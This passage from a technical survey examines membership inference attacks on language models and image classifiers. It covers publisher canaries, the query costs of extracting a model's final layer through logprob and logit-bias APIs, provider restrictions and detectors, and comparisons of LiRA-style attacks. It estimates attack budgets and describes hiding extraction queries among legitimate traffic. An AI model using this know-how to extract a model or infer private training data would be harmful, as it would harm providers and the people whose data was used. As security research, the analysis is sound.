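Zhang and colleagues raise a further objection, which would apply even if drafts and published texts were identical in style. Reviews, summaries and quotations of a published article can enter the training data even if the article itself does not, but an unpublished draft has none. The model could therefore predict the published version better than the draft without having trained on the published version.

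### Random insertions

Zhang and colleagues' preferred solution is to add something random to a text before publishing it. A news site could put a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, it would compute the model's loss on that number and on the alternatives it could have chosen, and rank them. If the model had never trained on the number, the real one would be no more likely to rank near the top than any other. With |𝒳| possible numbers, the chance of a false alarm from a number that ranks among the first *k* is

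$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the real number would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000 by coincidence. The site could also use fewer queries by comparing the real number with only 999 random alternatives. Treating a first place as evidence of membership would then have a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

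This works without retraining the model because the randomness comes from the publisher's choice of number. It works even if the model is unusual or the article is easy to predict. The bound also holds for any score fixed in advance, so an attacker with logit access could use the plain loss without recovering the final layer.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A model trained on the number once might not have learned it well enough to rank it highly, so a poor rank would not show that the developer had left the article out of the training data. If another website copied the article with its number, a high rank would not show which copy the developer had used. The method also cannot test anything already published without a random number.

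Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. A publisher can release a randomly watermarked version of a text and test for the watermark later, which works on the same principle. The publisher can also get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. A model would be extremely unlikely to produce such a passage by chance, so this method requires no random insertion and can work for older texts.

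## What the attack would require of a commercial service

Wang and colleagues could read every logit directly from the open Pythia models, but an attacker using a commercial service would have to collect them through its API. The attacker has to recover the final layer only once, which takes complete logit vectors for slightly more than *h* prompts. After that, the attacker needs a complete vector at every position of every candidate text and every labeled text used to train the classifier.

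### Queries per text

The estimates below are rough calculations, not published results. They assume a model with *h* = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 2,048 tokens, and a service that returns the top five logprobs and accepts a logit bias. One of the five logprobs must be for the reference token, so each query reveals four new logits.

Without the final layer, the attacker has to collect all 50,000 logits at each position. With it, 2,048 are enough, and the attacker can compute the others:

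$$\frac{50{,}000}{4} \times 2{,}048 = 25.6 \text{ million queries}, \qquad \frac{2{,}048}{4} \times 2{,}048 \approx 1.05 \text{ million queries}$$

Recovering the layer also takes about 25.6 million queries, so it saves work from the second text onwards. The next table repeats the calculation for two other kinds of service. Its last row uses 3.7 queries per logit, the figure for the best search that Carlini and colleagues found for services without logprobs.

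| What the service returns | Queries per text, layer unknown | Queries per text, layer known |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 logprobs, with logit bias | 25.6 million | 1.05 million |
| Top 20 logprobs, with logit bias | 5.4 million | 221,000 |
| No logprobs, with logit bias | 379 million | 15.5 million |

These figures are close to the minimum. Solving for 2,048 unknowns from exactly 2,048 rounded values can magnify the rounding errors, so a careful attacker would collect more values.

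An attacker recovering the layer can use any prompts, so they can make the model repeat one token and get logits at several positions per query. This does not work on a candidate text, because the bias stays the same throughout a query and cannot force the model to write a particular sequence of different tokens. The attacker therefore needs separate queries for each position. If a service returned logprobs for the prompt tokens and applied the bias there too, each query would cover the whole text, and 512 queries would be enough.

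Long prompts add to the cost. The prompts for recovering the layer can be as short as one token, but the prompts for testing a text average about 1,000 tokens. Each text therefore takes about 1.07 billion input tokens, even when the layer is already known. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs about $1,070, though a discount for repeated prompts would reduce it.

Training the classifier on 20,000 labeled texts, as Wang and colleagues did, would require about 21 billion queries and cost $21 million at the same price. At 1,000 queries per second, this would take eight months, and the attacker would have to start again if the provider changed the final layer before it finished. Shorter texts or fewer labels would reduce the cost, but nobody has published results for ModelStealing under those conditions.

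The plain loss test needs only the logprob of the actual next token at each position. An ordinary query returns it if that token is among the top five. Otherwise, a second query with a bias on the token shows how far its logprob is below the top token's. The test therefore takes at most 4,096 queries per text, about 1/256 as many as ModelStealing with the layer known, and needs labeled texts only to set a threshold.

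### Twenty logprobs without a logit bias

Without a logit bias, the attacker sees the same 20 tokens however often they repeat the prompt. If they know the layer, each logprob gives one equation, but the entries of the hidden state and the normalizing constant make 2,049 unknowns. Twenty equations are too few to determine the hidden state. For example, if the attacker saw only the highest logit in the earlier four-token example, 3 for *moon*, the hidden state could be (2, 1), which gives *mat* a logit of 2, or (1, 2), which gives it a logit of 1.

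The attacker also knows that the hidden tokens have lower logits than the visible ones and that all the probabilities add up to 1. These constraints narrow the possible values but are far from enough to determine 2,048 numbers. The attacker can't recover the layer by sending more prompts either, because each one adds 2,048 unknowns and only 20 equations.

However, a classifier may not need the whole hidden state. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information about a picture survives in a few logits. They showed vision-language models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked one-word questions such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict other facts about the scene from the logits for the first word of the answer. These are the results for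 Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the probe sees | Colour of the object asked about (chance 12%) | Size of that object (chance 50%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Logits of 30–40 fixed tokens | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Logits of about 500 fixed tokens | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
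| Top 20 logits only | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

The rows with fixed tokens give the probe more than an API user would normally get, because it receives the same tokens' logits for every picture, even when they rank far down the list. In the last row, which simulates a real service, the probe receives only the 20 highest logits for each question, and the researchers set all the others to the lowest of those 20. This removes much of the information, but not all of it. The colour scores are somewhat inflated because many of the questions named the colour, but the questions never mentioned the other objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues got results above chance with as few as 100 training queries, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000.

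These probes detect what is in the model's current input. The study did not test for membership, which concerns what the model saw during training, perhaps once and long ago. Still, the results suggest training a membership classifier directly on the top 20 logprobs at each position of labeled texts, an inexpensive experiment that would avoid both the bias and the recovery of the layer.

### What services offered in late 2026

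OpenAI's newest models return no logprobs. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2*, requests to GPT-6.2 must leave out the settings for logprobs and temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Developers who had turned reasoning off must also change that setting to "low". They could previously get logprobs from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when reasoning was off, but they can't with GPT-6.2.

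Even then, access was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.2 had stopped returning logprobs that it had returned a few days earlier. Another could get five per token from GPT-5.1 but only one from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Requesting more from those two models caused a server error. By late March 2026, a further test got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Other GPT-5 models rejected the request with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A few users' tests can't show what OpenAI's policy was, and the server errors look more like faults than deliberate restrictions.

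Older models offer more access. In October 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* listed up to 20 logprobs per output token and a logit bias from −100 to 100, with a warning that support varies by model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were still available, but OpenAI had scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the models in the 2024 stealing experiments, to shut down in September.

An attacker may not be able to combine the logit bias and top logprobs settings. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the top logprobs, so a biased query would return the same 20 tokens as an unbiased one. The reference page does not specify whether this restriction still applies.

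Any test that scores a given text faces two further obstacles. OpenAI used to return logprobs for the tokens of a prompt, but according to the current page, it now returns them only for tokens that the model generates. The service also treats the text as a message in a conversation, so the model replies to it instead of continuing it. With a reasoning model, the first visible word also depends on the reasoning before it, which can differ each time.

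*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) gives the best available overview of other providers. The table adds OpenAI's newest models and vLLM, a program that many companies use to run open-weight models.

| Service | Logprobs per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | None | OpenAI |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | Liu, Evans and Xiong |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Liu, Evans and Xiong |
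| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 | Liu, Evans and Xiong |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Liu, Evans and Xiong; Fedzechkina and colleagues |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Liu, Evans and Xiong |
| Models served with vLLM | Any number | Fedzechkina and colleagues |

The overview does not cover logit bias or logprobs for prompt tokens. Gemini's 20 logprobs would be enough for ModelStealing only if Google also let users apply a logit bias that changes them. Google offered a logit bias in early 2024, before it changed its service in response to the attack.

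Hosts of open-weight models may give the most access, but an attacker has little reason to steal anything there, because anyone can download the weights and compute the full gradient. The exception is a private fine-tuned version of an open model. If the fine-tuning left the final layer unchanged, the attacker can take the exact layer from the public model, without the unknown matrix *A*. But the attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model's loss with the public model's, as FLoRa does. This comparison needs far fewer logprobs and worked much better in published tests.

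### Restricting logprobs and logit bias

Withholding all logprobs, as OpenAI does with GPT-6.2, prevents a direct loss test and the cheaper versions of ModelStealing, but legitimate users lose a convenient measure of the model's confidence in each word. Text-only attacks remain possible, as does the slow search for logits if the service still accepts a logit bias. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported finding by trial that one GPT-5 model, since scheduled for shutdown, accepted a logit bias but not a request for logprobs.

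Hiding logprobs does not prevent a model from reproducing its training text. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that limiting how well an attacker can detect membership does not limit how easily the model can reproduce a protected passage, or vice versa.

Removing the logit bias is more targeted. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers complete outputs without the bias, although Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits. Developers would lose a useful tool for blocking unwanted words, forcing output into a fixed format and imitating fine-tuning. The loss test would still work at positions where the true token is in the top 20. Min-K% would be affected more, because it depends on the least likely tokens, which are most often missing from the top 20. If the service returned logprobs for prompt tokens, neither test would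 need a bias.

Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would keep some of the uses. They expect this to prevent their attack. However, repeated bans expose a full ranking of the tokens, and they could also expose the logits if the service returns logprobs and the attacker leaves one token unbanned as a reference. Limiting the list to 300 tokens would stop this for the model above, because the attacker could see only about 320 of the 2,048 logits needed per prompt.

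A service could also accept either a logit bias or a request for logprobs, but not both in the same query. Most developers would hardly notice the restriction. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it makes their attack about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the added expense is weak protection if one person can recover the layer and publish it.

This rule would not stop the loss test either. The attacker can get the top token's logprob from an unbiased query, then find the gap between the top token and the true one by searching over the bias. At about ten queries per search, a 2,048-token text would take roughly 22,500 queries.

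### Noise, rate limits and changes to the model

Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate but also makes the outputs less useful. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stays the same when a user repeats a prompt, because an attacker could otherwise average it away. Even this noise would barely affect the loss test on a long text. If the noise in each logprob had a standard deviation of 0.1 and was independent between positions, it would change the average loss over 2,048 tokens by only about 0.002.

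An overall limit on queries would affect ModelStealing long before it affected the loss test. Carlini and colleagues also propose limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt to a fifth of the hidden size the provider wants to protect. For *h* = 2,048, this allows about 410 queries, which is fewer than the 512 ModelStealing needs at each position but far more than the one the loss test needs. To enforce this limit against someone with many accounts, the provider would have to keep a shared record of all users' prompts, which creates a privacy risk.

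Another proposal is to disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to the final layer and feeding random noise into them, with weights too small to affect the predictions noticeably. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 instead of 768. It probably would not stop ModelStealing, because the real 768 dimensions are still in the recovered space, the classifier could learn to ignore the noisy ones, and the loss would barely change.

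A more thorough change would insert a nonlinear step before the final multiplication and make the layer that feeds that multiplication wider than the vocabulary. The logits would no longer lie in a low-dimensional space, but with 50,000 tokens the last matrix would have more than 2.5 billion entries instead of 102 million. Finlayson and colleagues mention models that read and write bytes instead of tokens, which avoid the bottleneck because there are only 256 possible bytes. Using one would require training a new model, and the small vocabulary would make complete logit vectors very easy to collect. Neither design would prevent the loss test.

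### Detecting the attack in a service's traffic

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns of queries without changing the API. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a vector that represents its meaning and compare batches of 1,500 queries with past legitimate traffic. They set the alarm threshold using legitimate traffic alone. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches and caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which one query in ten came from an attacker, and 59.0% of those in which one in twenty did.

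Those attackers were trying to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so the figures don't apply directly to ModelStealing. Hundreds of queries with the same prompt and different biases should be easier to spot, especially if the provider also monitors the bias settings. An attacker sending a million such queries would have to mix them with about 20 million others to keep them to one in twenty. The loss test sends at most two queries per position and could spread its few thousand queries over days, so a detector of this kind would be much more likely to miss it.

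## Why attacks on language models lag behind attacks on other models

The best attack on one image classifier identified 27.6% of its training images while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand. ModelStealing identified about 1% of members on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model while wrongly flagging five non-members in a thousand. The attacks on language models could be weak, because the strongest known methods require training hundreds of extra models, which is too expensive for a large language model. In that case, better attacks would close the gap. Or the models could retain so little about any one text that even an ideal attack would struggle.

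### The likelihood ratio attack

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which became the standard for attacks on classifiers. It judges each example by comparing the target with models that did and did not train on that example:

1. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, built like the target, on random halves of a suitable dataset. About half of them will have trained on any given example.
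2. The attacker measures every shadow model's loss on the example and sorts the losses into two groups, "in" and "out", according to whether the model trained on it.
3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group, which takes only a mean and a variance.
4. The attacker measures the target's loss ℓ on the example and compares how likely it is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

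A ratio above 1 favors membership. Suppose an attacker has eight shadow models and two texts on which the target has the same loss:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the four "in" models | 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0 |
| Losses of the four "out" models | 2.3, 2.4, 2.4, 2.5 | 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Target's loss | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 0.0001 |

Each group of losses has a standard deviation of 0.07. The target's loss on text A is 2.2, which is closer to the "in" average of 2.1 than to the "out" average of 2.4. That loss is about 20 times as likely if text A is a member, so if half the candidates are members, there is a 95% chance that text A is one. Text B is easier to predict, and models not trained on it have an average loss of 2.2, so it is almost certainly a non-member. The plain loss test would give the same result for both texts because the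 target's loss on each is 2.2.

A classifier's loss does not follow a normal distribution, so Carlini and colleagues first convert the model's confidence *p* in the correct label to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This spreads out the high values, turning confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 into 4.6 and 6.9.

The full attack is called *online* because the attacker must train shadow models on the example under test. An *offline* version takes less compute. It uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train before choosing what to test, and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a model that had not seen the example.

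### Results on image models

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of 60,000 small pictures, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Carlini and colleagues trained classifiers on 25,000 pictures from each, and a small GPT-2 language model on about half a million sentences from Wikipedia articles. They attacked each model with 256 shadow models.

| Target | Loss attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.001% FPR |
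|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.0% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 0.0% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| Small GPT-2 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

At these strict thresholds, LiRA did far worse on the language model than on the CIFAR-10 classifier, even though the language model had gone through its data 20 times. But LiRA's overall accuracy was slightly higher on the language model, at 65.6% compared with 63.8%. The language model seems to have leaked a little about many sentences, rather than a lot about a few examples as the classifier did. Part of the difference may come from the examples, since a single sentence gives an attack little information.

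*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, a later attack that needs fewer shadow models. RMIA divides the target's probability for an example by the average probability under the shadow models. It then computes the same ratio for many random examples, and the score is the share of them with a lower ratio than the original example. If the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. If 97 of 100 random examples have lower ratios, the score is 0.97. With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

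Attacks also work well on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023), Yan Pang and colleagues add different amounts of noise to a candidate image, compute gradients of the model's loss, and feed them to a classifier trained using shadow models. They report AUCs near 1.0. The gradient classifiers of Wang and colleagues also need the model's weights, but their best AUC on Pythia was 0.787. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, because researchers usually train diffusion models on small image collections for hundreds of passes.

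### LiRA on language models trained for the purpose

A CIFAR-10 classifier takes about six minutes to train, so an attacker can train hundreds. To test LiRA on language models with a similar number of shadow models, Hayes and Shumailov trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on C4, a public collection of web text. For each attack, they took twice as many texts as one model needed and trained 128 shadow models, each on a random half of the texts. Splitting the texts at random also rules out distribution shift between members and non-members.

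In the main experiment, each model trained for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | Training texts | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
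| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The researchers had expected similar scores at every size and could not fully explain the irregular pattern. When they instead trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were more vulnerable.

These results roughly separate the two causes. Weak attacks account for part of the gap. On the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 with 64 shadow models, and the reported percentage gains imply about 0.63 with eight and 0.56 with one. The last figure is close to the best scores Duan and colleagues got on Pythia without training any models. But the gains shrank as shadow models were added, and going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. RMIA did better than LiRA with four shadow models (0.643 compared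 with 0.594) but reached only 0.658 with 64.

Changing how often the model saw each text made a much larger difference. These are the AUCs for the 140-million-parameter model when it trained repeatedly on only 524,000 texts:

| Passes through the data | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 |
| 13 or more | close to 1 |

The attack was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the model. With the full 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of repetition, because the same model had an AUC of 0.678 after one pass when the researchers planned for a single pass and lowered the learning rate accordingly. In another test with the total amount of training held fixed, a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one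 trained once on all of it.

Dataset size also mattered. After a single pass, the 140-million-parameter model was most vulnerable when trained on about a million texts, with an AUC of 0.753. The AUC was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets. The low score for small datasets is probably an artifact of the single pass. With 50,000 texts in batches of 128, training ends after about 390 steps, before the model has learned much. Removing duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC (0.683 before and 0.680 after), but this removed only about 4% of the texts.

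Commercial models are much larger than the ones Hayes and Shumailov attacked, and they train on far more text. Even the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for the largest model they attacked. The extra data should make individual texts harder to detect, but the greater size may make them easier to detect. Using LiRA on Pythia to find out which effect is larger would require training dozens more models at the same scale.

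LiRA's most confident guesses about a 140-million-parameter language model trained in one pass over its data were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were members and 287 were not. With about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, this is a TPR of 0.010% at an FPR of 0.004%, or about 2.5 times better than chance. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA was 2,200 times better than chance at an even stricter threshold.

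None of the 713 members was practical to extract. For the most extractable one, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Texts were easier to identify as members if they were long, contained unusual words, or came late in training.

The outcome for a particular text also depended heavily on chance. Hayes and Shumailov attacked 64 models that had trained on different random halves of 16.8 million texts. When a text was a member, LiRA flagged it 54.3% of the time on average, and for many texts its answer was right on some models and wrong on others. A publisher who tests one article on one model gets a single decision. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of this work, adds that many such decisions are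 statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

In another experiment, LiRA's AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576 when it used the average logit over a text instead of the loss. Averaging discards almost everything that ModelStealing uses, so the experiment provides little evidence about gradients. It does suggest that the softmax, which compares the true token's logit with all the others, is an important part of the signal.

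### Does a gradient attack close the gap?

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that their supervised attack "closes the gap" between attacks on language models and the strongest attacks on other machine-learning models. The claim applies to the gradient classifier, which needs the model's weights, and not to ModelStealing.

| Attack | Target | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelStealing | Pythia 1B | 0.5% | 1.15% |
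| Gradient network (needs weights) | Pythia 1B | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| LiRA | Small GPT-2 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| LiRA | CIFAR-100 classifier | 0.1% | 27.6% |

The thresholds differ, but loosening a threshold never lowers the TPR, so at an FPR of 0.5% LiRA would catch at least 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and at least 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The gradient network's TPR is below the CIFAR-100 figure but in the same general range, so the claim is defensible if the network's scores are sound. LiRA's TPR is at least 7 times ModelStealing's on CIFAR-10 and at least 24 times on CIFAR-100.

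At an FPR of 1%, ModelStealing detected 2.1% of members. In the experiments reported in *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024), even the offline version of LiRA, which needs less compute, detected 6.9% on CIFAR-10 and 29.8% on CIFAR-100 at the same FPR. Nobody has published ModelStealing's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

The comparison is loose because almost everything else differs. A CIFAR classifier trains on a few tens of thousands of images up to about a hundred times each, while the Pythia models trained on nearly all of their data only once. LiRA's attacker has hundreds of shadow models, while Wang and colleagues' attacker has 20,000 labeled texts. Each CIFAR example is a tiny image, while each language-model example is a passage of 2,048 tokens. The CIFAR experiments also split a single dataset at random and don't have the deduplication problem of the Pile tests.

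The results of Hayes and Shumailov are another reason for caution about the gradient network. LiRA had an AUC of 0.553 on their 1-billion-parameter model, and they describe its performance as an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve in their setting. The gradient network had an AUC of 0.777 on a model of the same size trained on about 15 times as much text. The limit does not strictly apply to the gradient network, because LiRA uses only the loss and a gradient could contain evidence that the loss does not. Still, such a large advantage would be surprising, and it could also come from a flaw in the test set or from the software bug that led to the paper's withdrawal.

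### Imitating the target to build shadow models

ModelStealing copies one layer exactly. An attacker can also train imitations of the whole model on its outputs, called *distillation*, and use them as shadow models. This addresses a practical weakness of LiRA, which works best when the shadow models have the same architecture as the target. Outsiders often do not know that architecture.

In *ℓ-Leaks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a single shadow model to match the target's logits on the attacker's own data. They divide the logits by a constant before applying the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even and preserves information about the less likely classes. For example, a picture of a 3 might get a small but noticeable probability of being a 2. When Li and colleagues removed every 2 from the shadow model's training images, the model still recognized 920 of 1,032 test images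 of 2s, having learned about them only from the target's logits for other digits.

The attacker then trains a membership classifier on the shadow model, whose training data is known, and applies it to the target. Li and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members caught. Replacing an ordinary shadow model with one that imitates the target raised the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.62 to 0.91 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These scores are weak evidence that the attacker can identify members confidently, because if half the candidates are members, calling every candidate a member scores 0.67.

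In GLiRA, Galichin and colleagues combine imitation with LiRA and report results at low FPRs. They train 128 shadow models on images that the target never saw, adjusting each one until its outputs match the target's on those images, and then run offline LiRA with them. Each shadow model approximates how this particular target would behave on an image outside its training set, which makes unusually high confidence easier to detect.

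GLiRA has one version that matches probabilities and another that matches logits, which usually worked better at low FPRs. Using centered logprobs instead of the true logits made no significant difference. These are the TPRs at 0.1% FPR for a ResNet-34 target. The researchers removed the CIFAR-10 images from CINIC-10, a larger collection that includes them.

| Shadow models | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
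|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | Offline LiRA | 2.3% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Same architecture | GLiRA, matching logits | 6.1% | 17.6% | 5.0% |
| Different architecture | Offline LiRA | 3.2% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Different architecture | GLiRA, matching logits | 4.7% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

Imitation roughly doubled the TPR on CIFAR-100, whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. On CINIC-10 the gains were smaller, and a simpler attack came close to GLiRA at an FPR of 0.01%. GLiRA also did worse when the attacker's images came from a different source than the target's.

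GLiRA would be much harder to apply to a pretrained language model. On CIFAR-10, it needs ten logits for each of at most 30,000 images, or at most 300,000 in total. Pythia produces about 100 million logits for a single text of 2,048 tokens, and imitating a language model takes far more than one text. The attacker would then have to train many imitations, each nearly as capable as the target.

The imitations would also have to be extremely accurate. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the extra drop in loss on members was only 0.06 per token, and one pass of pretraining probably produces a smaller one. The loss of Gharami and colleagues' imitation was 0.07 per token higher than the original's. That error would cancel out if it were the same for every text, but if it varied between texts, it could easily hide the difference between members and non-members.

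The attacker also needs data that resembles the target's training data but doesn't contain the text under test. A popular text is hard to exclude because copies and quotations of it may be all over the web. Self-prompt calibration uses a similar idea on fine-tuned models, but those models have often seen a small dataset several times, and the attacker needs only one imitation model.

### How much of the gap comes from overfitted classifiers

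The high attack scores on image classifiers may be misleading. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier tests used classifiers that were unusually confident about their training images. The paper's reproduction of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 93.6% of new images correctly, but its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images.

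They retrained the classifiers with common methods to reduce overfitting, such as distorting the images more during training and randomly switching off parts of the network. In a third version, they started from a model already trained on another image collection. They also ran tests on a dataset of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on new images | New-image loss ÷ training loss | LiRA's AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
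|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 71 | 0.765 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.658 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Also pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.566 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 0.883 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 0.753 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Also pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 0.678 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.531 | 0.3% |
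| Traffic signs | Also pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.517 | 0.1% |

LiRA lost most of its power against pretrained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. These classifiers also used a different architecture, so pretraining may not fully explain the drop in LiRA's power. Across 41 configurations, LiRA's success rose with the ratio between the two losses.

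A language model trained in a single pass over its data belongs at the low end of that scale, because each batch of text is new to it. LiRA's AUCs on the pretrained classifiers ranged from 0.517 to 0.678, and Hayes and Shumailov found a similar range, 0.547 to 0.699, for one-pass language models. Measured by AUC, attacks on language models barely lag behind attacks on classifiers when neither kind of model overfits.

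Jebreel and Sánchez also object to how researchers set thresholds. Most choose the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the target's own labeled data, which an outside attacker doesn't have. When thresholds came from shadow models and 1% of candidates were members, LiRA's precision at a nominal FPR of 0.1% was 51% on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, 22% on the less overfitted one and 5% on the pretrained one. The published ModelStealing scores also use thresholds set on the test data, so a real attacker would face the same difficulty.

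The images LiRA flagged changed from run to run. At an FPR of 0.001%, it flagged 4,833 images at least once over 12 runs that differed only in their random choices, but only 367 of them in all 12. Its overall ranking of the images was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

The study covers only small and medium-sized classifiers. Even when these were better trained, LiRA's most confident guesses were more reliable on them than on language models. LiRA could flag about 60 training images on the less overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 16 on the pretrained one, before flagging any non-member. These counts assume the best possible threshold for each target. On the one-pass language model, more than a quarter of LiRA's 1,000 most confident guesses were wrong, although the candidates included millions of members.
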